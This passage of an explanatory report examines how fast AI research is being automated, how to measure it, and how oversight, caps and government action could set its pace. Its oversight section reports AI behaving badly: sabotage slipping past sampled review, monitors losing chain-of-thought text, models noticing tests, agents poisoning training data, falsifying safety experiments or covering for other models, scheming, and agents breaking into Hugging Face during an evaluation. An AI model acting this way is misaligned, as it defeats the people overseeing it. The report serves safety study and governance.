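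Labour therefore accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%, whatever the size of the gain, as long as the two grow by the same factor. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% that METR attributes to AI, and so attributes 44% to AI and 36% to research compute. The remaining 20% still has other causes.

The table applies both sets of shares to METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up. The shares are proportions of the speed-up's logarithm, so the factors in each column multiply to 1.9.

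| Cause | METR | Tadepalli |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistance | 80% (factor of 1.67) | 44% (factor of 1.33) |
| Faster growth in research compute | Not separated | 36% (factor of 1.26) |
| Other causes | 20% (factor of 1.14) | 20% (factor of 1.14) |

On METR's attribution, AI alone would have made Anthropic's progress about two-thirds faster. On Tadepalli's, it would have made it about one-third faster.

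Tadepalli infers the growth in Anthropic's research compute from the company's incentives, not from figures for its chips. Anthropic may have found it hard to expand experiments so much, since it must buy the chips or divert them from training and customers. If the cost of extra compute rises steeply, the company will add less of it, and more of the credit will belong to AI. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of an additional unit of compute rose about 2.5-fold each time the company doubled its use.

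Anthropic might also have been slow to increase its research compute in response. In the example with a fourfold gain in productivity, AI would get 80% of the combined credit if research compute had risen only about 1.5-fold. Tadepalli finds such a small increase implausible after a full year, because how to allocate compute is one of the decisions that frontier companies think about most.

Giving labour a much larger weight in the formula, such as 0.9, would also restore most of AI's share. But Tadepalli cites Epoch AI's estimates that companies spend less on research staff than on research compute. If they spend on each input roughly in proportion to what it contributes, a weight of 0.9 is far too high.

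Some of the interviews in METR's report support Tadepalli. One Anthropic researcher said that a lack of ideas and compute held them back, but that coding no longer did. METR expected no serious shortage of compute for experiments over the next twelve months, and Tadepalli takes this to mean that Anthropic can keep adding compute. The growth figures that could settle the dispute are not public.

If Tadepalli is right, Cotra's twofold to threefold speed-up in algorithmic progress would also require researchers to be only two to three times as productive, rather than ten, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. This is because when labour and research compute grow by the same factor, software progress speeds up by that factor. Two to three times is below the median answer in Anthropic's March poll and much closer to Greenblatt's estimate.

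The two explanations can overlap, because the extra chips may have been worth buying only because AI had made researchers more productive. If so, AI caused part of the gain that Tadepalli credits to compute. But a company with a fixed stock of chips could not have achieved that part of the gain, so Tadepalli's lower figure is more relevant to a software-driven explosion.

The distinction could also affect Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To cross it, progress must be at least twice as fast as the quickest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause, as opposed to more compute or other inputs. Tadepalli's split makes the second condition harder to meet. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*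 (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic had passed its early warning threshold by July.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI's data concern an earlier stage of development than the benchmarks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published a record of how well the company's models predict text after pre-training, and proposed it as a measure that developers could compare and use in shared safety standards. The measure is called loss, or log-perplexity:

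loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. If a model always gives the right token a probability of one half, its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Its perplexity, e raised to the power of the loss, is 2, which means its uncertainty equals that of a choice between two equally likely options.

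*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of their training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If the figures use natural logarithms, the annual decline in perplexity rose from about 2% to about 14%.

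This does not mean OpenAI's researchers work seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a company trains a larger model or uses more data, and nobody knows how much research each hundredth of a point requires. The steeper line is also based on less than ten months of data.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that needs no help from AI. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. Then came a model code-named Spud, in around March 2026, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could have applied a backlog of ordinary human research and then used computing power that it had been unable to use well before. The timing fits, because the break in METR's graph comes at almost the same point. gw does not claim that this is definitely what happened, but considers it the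 explanation that others have to beat.

If gw is right, the slow years before 2026 and the fast months since should be measured together. Spreading the recent gains over the whole period would give a much smaller change in pace. Under this explanation, the decline in loss should also slow again once OpenAI has worked through the backlog.

Other measures do not show the same break. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, has stayed on its earlier trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the measures differ because some models use additional output tokens better than others. If so, better next-token prediction need not bring an equal gain on tasks where a model can write at length before answering. METR published the hypothesis in a note that had less review than its usual research.

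Anthropic has released its own loss curve, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. A company could therefore speed up greatly without any change in its loss curve, or improve its loss without becoming much faster at producing useful models. Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training.

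OpenAI's record is weaker evidence of AI-driven acceleration than the factor of seven suggests. It is good evidence that pre-training has started to improve quickly again, but it doesn't show whether people or AI did the research.

### Acceleration and feedback

Research at Anthropic has probably become faster, and METR would not be surprised by a speedup anywhere between 1.3x and 3x. AI assistance appears to be a substantial cause, whether its share is closer to 44% or 80%. No comparable outside estimate exists for OpenAI or any other company.

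A self-sustaining loop would also require progress to keep accelerating. Suppose better tools double the pace of research once, so that a capability index that used to rise 15 points a year rises 30 points every year. In a self-sustaining loop, it might rise 30 points in the first year, 45 in the second and 70 in the third. The two cases look the same after one year, and METR has only about a year of data from the faster period. Fitting a straight line to that year also assumes a constant pace, so the slope cannot show whether progress was still getting faster.

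Cunningham and colleagues' definition also requires the loop to keep going without growth in outside inputs, but Anthropic's inputs grew throughout. Nobody has seen how the pace of research at a frontier company changes when its AI systems improve but its chips and staff stay the same.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, although Anthropic redacted much of the detail. A better model also takes time to affect research, because staff have to learn what it can do and their discoveries then have to go into a training run that may take months. Benchmark scores therefore don't yet reflect the full effect of the models that Anthropic's researchers began using in 2026.

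## Can people oversee automated research and set its pace?

If nothing technical stops research from speeding up, the slowest step may be people checking the work. If human review makes up a tenth of today's work and gets no faster, Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to tenfold. Unlike a chip shortage, this limit would disappear as soon as a company decided to drop the review.

Oversight therefore helps determine which trajectory research follows. If people insist on understanding each step before the next begins, research speeds up and then levels off. If they stop checking, they remove one obstacle to an explosion and may not notice when something goes wrong. They could also keep approving work they no longer understand, which would neither slow research much nor make it safer.

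### Why review falls behind

Automated researchers can write far more than people can read. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, considers 10,000 of them, each producing about 1,000 tokens a second:

10⁴ researchers × 10³ tokens per second × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 10¹² tokens per day

A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would get through about 600 million words a week, or roughly 10⁸ a day. The AI researchers would therefore write about 10,000 times as much as the people could read. Summaries would close that gap only if they cut every 100,000 words, about the length of a novel, to ten.

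Lermen expects the ratio to reach about a million by 2030 if computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year and the number of AI researchers grows with it. The ratio would reach about 4.5 million if growth matched Epoch AI's latest figure for the capacity to run agents, which is 4.6-fold a year.

A thousand tokens a second is fast for a single agent, but even at a tenth of that speed, agents would produce a thousand times more than people could read. A better objection is that nobody needs to read it all. Managers don't read their employees' rough notes, and a computer can check whether a faster program still gives the right answer. Reading a random sample also works well for common faults, but poorly for rare ones. Suppose reviewers read 100 pieces of work out of a million. If 5% of the pieces contain a certain mistake, the reviewers have a 99% chance of seeing it. If only 100 of the million contain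 deliberate sabotage, they have a 1% chance of seeing any of it.

To catch rare faults, companies would need AI monitors that look at everything and pass suspicious cases to people. Some monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Researchers from most of the major AI companies have called this an opportunity for safety, but Lermen points out that models don't always write down the reasoning behind their answers. Some experimental models reason in internal numerical states instead of words. If that turned out to be more efficient, AI researchers might adopt it, and these monitors would lose the text they depend on.

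People also get worse at checking. Studies of other kinds of automation have found that people double-check less after the first few rounds of good results. Chan and colleagues add that as people do less of the research, they could lose the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems. Researchers learn to recognise subtle bugs partly by spending days on similar ones. Attendance at OpenAI's office hours for failed experiments fell in 2026, probably because agents had become more helpful, but the drop also left researchers with fewer chances to learn from each other's failures.

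Any fault that people miss can spread to later models, because AI systems write training data, grade answers and help test their successors. If a model gives high grades to confident answers even when they are wrong, the next model may learn to sound confident. The fault could also be deliberate. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI agents with their own goals might plant dangerous knowledge or goals in training data, falsify safety experiments, or fail to report another model's harmful behavior.

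Testing each new model before using it would catch some of this, but models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model mentioned being tested in about 1% of transcripts, while probes of its internal activity detected awareness of testing in 29%, according to figures that Lermen collected. Suppressing that awareness made misaligned behavior modestly more common. Agents have also acted outside their intended limits. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

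### Automating safety research

AI systems might also do much of the work of making AI safe, including alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith argues that people have "a real shot" at automating it safely. Carlsmith mainly worries that AI will massively accelerate work on capabilities while safety still depends on human researchers, who are slow and scarce.

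The first goal in Carlsmith's plan is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI system that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building one should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people, and the MVP could then help with the rest of the alignment problem. People would not have to hand over control. They could evaluate the research as it appeared and intervene only when they found a problem, so their review would not necessarily delay the research.

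The plan to automate alignment research depends on people being able to tell good research from bad. Carlsmith expects this to be easiest where the goal is to raise a score, as in much of capabilities research. He expects it to be harder in ordinary science, where people ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, and hardest in conceptual research, where they can do little except think about the arguments. Much alignment research resembles ordinary science, so Carlsmith would automate that part first, then use it to develop better ways of evaluating the conceptual part.

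The AI systems must also not be scheming, or secretly working to gain power. A scheming system could sabotage its research or withhold good ideas. Developers would have to prevent scheming, detect it, or find a way to get safe, expert-level research from the system anyway, an option Carlsmith calls "quite scary". Even a trustworthy system would need enough time, data, computing power and staff.

Lermen doubts that safety research can keep up with capabilities research, because capabilities are easier to score. The best systems solved about 20% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and more than 85% by early 2026, but no comparable score exists for whether a model is honest or avoids seeking power. Oversight is also circular, because checking automated research at scale requires a reliable AI overseer, and producing one is itself a goal of alignment research.

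Experience so far fits both views. Anthropic's agents beat human experts on the weak-to-strong problem, which is real safety research, but only after people had defined it. Models also did worse than people when METR had them score philosophical arguments, which takes the same kind of judgement as conceptual research.

Even a large speed-up in safety research may not be enough if capabilities research speeds up more. If AI makes capabilities research ten times faster and safety research five times faster, then after a year capabilities will have made ten years of progress at the old pace and safety will have made five. Safety research could catch up in one more year, but only if capabilities research stopped during that year. This is why Carlsmith considers restraint on capabilities extremely important even if automated safety research succeeds.

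### Anthropic's early-warning threshold

Companies need to know when automation has gone far enough to require more caution. Anthropic's early-warning threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly caused by AI. Crossing it means that dangerous abilities could arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare safeguards. It does not mean that a catastrophe is likely, because the threshold measures the speed of research rather than how much damage a model could do.

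In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from automated R&D as low. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company was less confident in this rating than before, and its best task-based tests had become too easy to be informative. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) describes a private version of the report in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a speedup of more than two times plausible.

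METR read the private version and calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that progress had become 1.97 times as fast. In its review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

METR had also reviewed Anthropic's February report and agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence Anthropic presented. One criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it. A threshold based on speed covers that possibility.

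But speed is hard to measure precisely, and a figure of 1.97 is too close to the threshold to show whether Anthropic has crossed it. The answer can also come late. METR published its review 16 weeks after 15 July, and in that time a company moving at double its old pace makes progress that would previously have taken more than seven months. Anthropic also has considerable control over when outsiders check its judgement. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the August report but had not used it.

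### Proposals to set the pace

Some people inside the leading companies now want to set the pace of research deliberately. Brinsa recounts that in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was increasingly building its own successors and called on the industry to slow down. A shared slowdown would have to be verifiable, or each company would suspect the others of continuing in secret.

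In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The pace of research would then depend directly on oversight. But Altman and Brockman did not propose a level for the first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for violations.

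They favour measuring capability by perplexity, the text-prediction score that OpenAI published in November. One advantage is that it reflects better algorithms as well as more chips. If training efficiency triples every year, a company with a fixed amount of computing power can still train a much better model each year, so a limit on training compute alone would gradually become less effective. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute, though not necessarily the right basis.

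On 4 December, Kaplan offered to work on shared measures and wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". But Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. A cap would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which perplexity does not measure. Kaplan warned that this "may be a more dangerous path", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

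Models with the same pretraining loss can differ in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. That 15.5-point gap is close to the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, though the two scales may not match exactly. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures aren't directly comparable. Measuring loss on a shared text would fix this, provided nobody trained on it.

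Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used open-weight models, which anyone can download, to estimate how much a cap might slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% interval: 35–75%). If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov calls far from certain, a cap would at best roughly halve the pace of progress. The real effect could be smaller, because companies would probably move chips and researchers from pre-training to post-training.

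Under a perplexity cap, a self-reinforcing loop could still develop in post-training. Ord expects post-training improvements to run out eventually if the underlying model never changes, so the cap might prevent a long explosion but allow a short one.

A cap on research compute would restrict experiments directly. In the formula Tadepalli uses, where research compute has an exponent of 0.45, halving compute would slow software progress by about 27%, and halving the pace would require cutting compute by nearly 80%. The effect would be greater if extra researchers could not make up for missing experiments. A cap would therefore slow progress most if chips were already a bottleneck, and least if AI researchers could make rapid progress without large experiments, which is the case that most worries the cap's supporters.

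### Minimum safeguards and government action

Clymer and colleagues are more concerned with keeping people in control of research than with slowing it. Their paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. In 2024, a group of international scientists called for a red line: no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues point out that nobody had made clear what counts as meaningful approval.

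They recommend four minimum measures. By the time AI agents automate most of a company's internal research and engineering, the company should:

- thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how it trains, tests and safeguards its systems, and
- be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.

By the time agents can dramatically accelerate progress towards catastrophic capabilities, it should also:

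- quickly tell its home government about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research, and
- have enough security to stop people or AI systems from stealing its critical software.

Clymer and colleagues also mention compute limits on experiments, but mainly as a way to stop agents from using chips for unauthorised work.

A company reaches the first stage when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. If AI doubled everyone's output, the two losses would be about equal. Estimates of the productivity gain at Anthropic range from about 1.5-fold to 12-fold, so Anthropic may well have reached this stage already. Clymer and colleagues warned in April 2025 that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

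The second stage may never happen, because it requires agents to reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for instance within a year, with limited computing power and help from only a handful of people. Clymer and colleagues are highly uncertain whether software can improve that fast.

Chan and colleagues' first of three priorities for governments is to find out what is happening inside AI companies. Developers use their newest systems internally before anyone outside sees them, so governments could require reports on automation and independent evaluations before internal use. They could also place auditors or supervisors inside companies, as regulators already do in nuclear power and banking.

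The second priority is to develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion. Governments could make continued development depend on adequate monitoring, or limit how much capabilities may rise within a set period. They could also require companies to test some automated researchers on isolated networks, and prepare to pause particular research jobs in data centres. To reduce the risk of conflict, countries could share information about incidents and negotiate agreements on destabilising uses of AI.

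The third priority is to prepare society to adapt. This includes emergency plans, faster government decision-making, defences against misuse, and legal safeguards against officials who use AI to escape normal checks on their power. These preparations would not slow research, but they would give people a better chance of coping if the attempt to slow it failed.

### Which trajectories the measures would rule out

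The measures differ in which trajectories they would close off, even if companies complied fully.

| Measure | What it could rule out | What it would leave possible |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval of every new model | An explosion without human involvement | Fast progress between approvals, or approval without understanding |
| Cap on perplexity | An explosion that depends on better pre-training | Rapid gains from post-training |
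| Cap on research compute | An explosion that needs many large experiments | An explosion driven by small experiments and better code |
| Limit on capability gains per year | Any software-driven explosion, if tests capture the gains | Steady progress up to the limit |
| Reporting and outside audits | An explosion hidden from governments | Every trajectory, if nobody acts on the information |
| The four minimum measures | No trajectory directly | Every trajectory, with less risk of theft and undetected misuse |

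A limit on yearly gains looks the most effective, but it depends on tests that companies cannot game and that are still hard enough to measure models' progress. If research is going to slow down anyway, the limit would have little benefit or downside, because progress would rarely reach it.

Human approval keeps people involved even when they have no technical advantage over AI systems. It slows research by only seconds if all it requires is a signature, but could slow it by months if it requires a serious attempt to understand a new model.

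### Competition, verification and the cost of delay

A company that slows down can lose its lead. Suppose it is four months ahead of its closest rival and halves its pace while the rival keeps going at full speed. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after eight months. Altman and Brockman make a similar point when they argue for shared rules that would keep cautious companies from falling behind. According to Constantin, OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". This suggests that a company can stop on its own for a short time, but not that it could do so for years.

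Governments face similar pressure. Chan and colleagues warn that a country might use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that its rivals might act first to prevent this. An agreement between companies in one country would not solve that problem.

Any agreement also requires a way to catch cheating. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but the same chips can switch between serving customers and running experiments, and a better algorithm may be a few lines of code. Kaplan's proposal includes evaluators who work inside the companies, according to The Rupture Brief. When METR assessed Anthropic's acceleration, it saw extensive internal data, but because of Anthropic's redactions, the public has to trust METR's judgment. Rival companies and governments may demand more than an evaluator's word before they agree to slow down.

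A government that can stop research could also abuse that power. Chan and colleagues give the example of badly designed rules that let a government slow every company except a favoured one. That company could then gain the unchecked power that the rules were supposed to prevent. Clear public criteria and court review would make such favouritism harder, but they would also make it harder for the government to intervene within days.

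Slower research also delays benefits. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and other technologies forward by years or decades, so slowing it would hurt people who would have benefited from them. The length of the delay depends on what a government restricts. A cap on automated AI research would still let scientists use existing systems to look for drugs, and governments could support that work with funding and computing power. The delay also depends on how much time better AI could save in developing a cure, since new treatments would still have to go through clinical trials.

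## What researchers expect, and which measurements could tell the trajectories apart

Anyone who wants to set the pace of AI research needs some idea of which trajectory it is on. The people closest to the research disagree about this, and their views depend partly on where they work.

### Inside and outside the companies

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Even so, in 16 interviews people doubted explosive growth for technical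 reasons.

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through step-by-step improvements. Academics more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough, though one professor saw nothing to stop AI from doing a PhD student's work.

The interviewees offered several explanations for the divide. Company researchers have watched many predicted limits fail, and their leaders encourage them to discuss self-improvement. In academia, criticism earns respect, and one PhD student said that raising such scenarios could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join a frontier company, and those companies have an incentive to impress investors. Agreement among company researchers is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views independently.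 They know more than outsiders about what the newest models can do, but no one has yet seen whether full automation leads to runaway progress.

Selection also affected who took part in the study. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 participated. They found ten of the 25 through professional contacts or recommendations, and most of the others through papers or workshops on related subjects. They looked for people with contrary views, but a researcher who dismisses the subject has little reason to spend an hour discussing it. The finding that 20 of the 25 were worried therefore doesn't mean that 80% of AI researchers are. The study also defined automated research broadly, as any AI system able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models, which by late 2026 includes tools in daily use.

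### What earlier interviews got right

The eight researchers whom Owen interviewed in 2024 disagreed widely about the next five years. Two predicted agents that could carry out experiments from a plain-language description, which might automate half or more of their work. Two expected only modest effects, and one of the eight called a 20–50% gain in productivity an extremely optimistic upper limit. Less than halfway through the five years, Greenblatt's cautious estimate of the gain at Anthropic is already slightly above that limit. All eight expected automation to concentrate on coding and debugging rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results, and that prediction has held up better.

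Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports a smaller set of interviews, from March 2024, about what would happen after full automation. Five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined that their company had 30 digital copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company would have 900 times as much research labour, while its computing power for experiments and training kept growing as usual.

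The researchers thought AI progress might become roughly 2 to 20 times as fast, with computing power for experiments as the main bottleneck. The formula Tadepalli uses, with an exponent of 0.55 for labour, would give a speed-up of about 42 times (900^0.55). Even the most optimistic interviewee therefore expected extra labour to help less than that formula implies.

Three of the five gave estimates for more than one period, which suggests how they expected the pace of progress to change. One thought that three years of normal progress would take two years and that 30 years' worth would take ten, so the speed-up would grow from 1.5 to 3 times. Another also expected the speed-up to grow. The third expected the first three years' worth of progress to come ten times as fast, but ten years' worth only about three times as fast, as though the easy gains would soon run out. Forethought found the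 interviewees through existing contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress, yet even this group expected such a strong bottleneck.

### Forecasts of different events

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The respondents estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed, meaning that "effective compute" would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines larger training runs with better algorithms, so it increases fourfold if computing power doubles and algorithms need half as much of it.

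The specialists' median estimate of the chance of a threefold acceleration was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups supposed that AI systems did better than people at open-ended research projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%. METR concludes that such a result would settle most of the groups' disagreement on this question, though both would still think the acceleration unlikely. This may be partly because the two years would have to begin by January 2027, so an acceleration that started in 2028 would not count.

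The groups disagreed far more about consequences. The survey covered four extreme events, including unprecedented changes in world energy use and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. For each event, the specialists' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when the forecasters assumed a tenfold acceleration. METR treats all these results as only suggestive, because the sample was small and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

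Forecasters also have a poor record on AI benchmarks. In a late-2025 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. According to a reader's comment, this meant solving five of 15 problems, so the jump may look larger than it was. Forecasters who underestimate benchmark scores may still be right about the pace of research, because high scores on coding tests do not by themselves speed up the rest of the research process.

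Individual forecasts seem to differ even more, but they often concern different events:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | AI that could plausibly build its own successor without people | 60% or more by the end of 2028, 30% by the end of 2027 |
| hashcollision | AI that improves itself through the whole research process without people | Under 10% by 2028 |
| METR's specialists | Threefold acceleration for two years | 20% before 2029 |
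| METR's superforecasters | The same | 8% before 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | A company would rather lose its software engineers than its AI coding tools | Median of mid-2028, as of early 2026 |
| Eth and Davidson | A software-driven explosion, if AI does all the research and nobody slows it | 30–60%, no date |

Clark describes the event in two ways. The start of the essay refers to a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", and a passage near the end refers to a stage at which "a frontier model is able to autonomously train a successor version of itself". Training a successor is a narrower job than building one if people have already chosen the data and methods. Both descriptions concern what a system *can* do, so a company could have such a system while its staff still made the decisions.

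hashcollision sets a higher bar, because the system would have to run the whole research process with near-perfect reliability. Some of the gap between 60% and 10% therefore comes from the definitions. The rest is a real disagreement about what research requires. Clark thinks the field advances mostly by making systems larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so AI could push itself forward without radical new ideas. hashcollision puts more weight on judgement and on knowledge that nobody has written down.

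It may also be hard to tell who was right. A reader of hashcollision's reply pointed out that Anthropic is unlikely to test whether one of its models could create the next one on its own. Clark says that if automated AI R&D has not arrived by the end of 2028, it would mean that current methods have some fundamental deficiency that people must fix.

None of these figures alone is the probability of an intelligence explosion. Multiplying Clark's 60% by Eth and Davidson's 30–60% gives an 18–36% chance that AI becomes able to do the research by the end of 2028 and an explosion follows at some point. Using hashcollision's 10% instead of Clark's 60% gives at most 3–6%. The calculation is rough because Clark's event does not guarantee that AI can do *all* the research, but it shows that someone could accept Clark's forecast and still think an explosion unlikely.

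### Why new evidence may not settle the dispute

Toner and colleagues found that evidence may not settle which camp is right before the event, so an explosion might be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Each camp can explain a surprising result as a temporary departure from the trend it expects. For example, either camp could fit AI's early trouble with a mouse and keyboard to its own view by blaming limited intelligence or poor software tools. If AI then learned to use a computer well, people who expected slow progress could say the task was unusually easy to automate.

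Forecasts can also change mainly for reasons other than new evidence. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's views have changed since *AI 2027* more because of improvements to its model than because of new data.

Predictions are easier to test when people commit to details beforehand, because otherwise they can explain away almost any result. Someone who blames poor tools for AI's limitations could predict how well it will use a computer within a year of getting better tools. Someone who expects a bottleneck could name the task and predict how long it will take to automate.

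Many of Field and colleagues' interviewees named possible milestones. One frontier-company researcher suggested a 40-hour time horizon, which might take another five doublings at about four months each, putting it in spring 2027. GPT-6 Astra reportedly got there early, reaching about a work week by November 2026, yet people still set the direction of research. A more useful test, proposed by a researcher at a large technology company, is whether models get better at judging research ideas in fields whose papers they have not trained on. Improvement would count against the view that AI is only taking over the easy tasks.

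### What to measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far automation has gone and how it affects progress and oversight. Toner and colleagues list many of the same measures.

AI systems take over nearly all the work in both the runaway and fading trajectories, so only the pace of progress can tell them apart. People remain essential in both the bottlenecked and human-centred trajectories, but their work differs between the two. The table shows what each trajectory would imply for the main measures.

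| Measure | Runaway | Fading | Bottlenecked | Human-centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for AI software to double in efficiency | Keeps getting shorter | Gets longer despite more automation | Gets shorter, then levels off | May get much shorter while people stay involved |
| Computing power's share of R&D spending | Approaches 100% | Rises, but buys less progress | Levels off as scarce staff stay valuable | Levels off as people take on new work |
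| Researchers' time | Little research work left | Mostly supervising agents, then little | Concentrated on the same few tasks | Keeps moving to new kinds of task |
| Size of delegated tasks | Grows to whole research programmes | Also grows, with smaller gains | Stops growing at certain decisions | Grows, but new tasks need people |
| Internal models' lead over public ones | Widens | Narrows as progress slows | Widens, then steadies | Depends on how fast progress becomes |

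The first row is the most important for detecting an explosion, but it is easy to misread. If software efficiency doubles in six months, then in four and a half, then in three and a half, progress is accelerating. A growing supply of chips could be the cause, so the company would also have to report how much computing power its research used. Chan and colleagues point out that this measure also doesn't show whether the best possible score on a test is rising. The computing power needed to score 50% could fall every year while the best possible score stays at 75%.

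The spending measure is simple to calculate:

computing power's share = R&D spending on computing power ÷ total R&D spending × 100

If a company spends $4 billion on computing power for R&D and $1 billion on staff and everything else, computing power makes up 80% of that spending. If computing power rises to $9 billion and the rest stays the same, its share rises to 90%. The increase could come from AI systems replacing human researchers or from a larger training run. Separate figures for training, experiments and agents would help distinguish these cases. Automation becomes the more likely explanation if computing power for internal agents grows faster than computing power for customers.

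Staff numbers are of limited help in telling the trajectories apart. Human work can become more valuable shortly before full automation, because each person directs more AI labour, so a company heading for an explosion might keep hiring until AI could do the last human task. Toner and colleagues suggest looking at which jobs change. Fewer junior engineers and more research scientists would be a sign that a company expects to automate engineering first, but hiring also depends on the wider economy.

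How researchers spend their time would most clearly distinguish a bottleneck from an expanding pie. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours a week writing code and 10 choosing experiments, and agents take over the coding. If choosing experiments is the bottleneck, the researcher may spend all 40 hours on it and complete at most four times as many projects. In the human-centred trajectory, much of the freed time would go to work that hardly existed before, such as designing tests for a new ability. Chan and colleagues suggest software that classifies the activity on researchers' screens. Its list of activities would need continual updating to capture new kinds of work. The software would miss thinking done away from the computer, and staff may object to the monitoring.

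Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how often people have to review or intervene in delegated tasks, and counting the improvements for which an AI system would deserve to be first author. If agents start to earn that credit for new research directions as well as for faster code, the bottleneck view becomes harder to defend. The count would not rule out a fading trajectory, because AI could deserve credit for almost every improvement even as the improvements got smaller.

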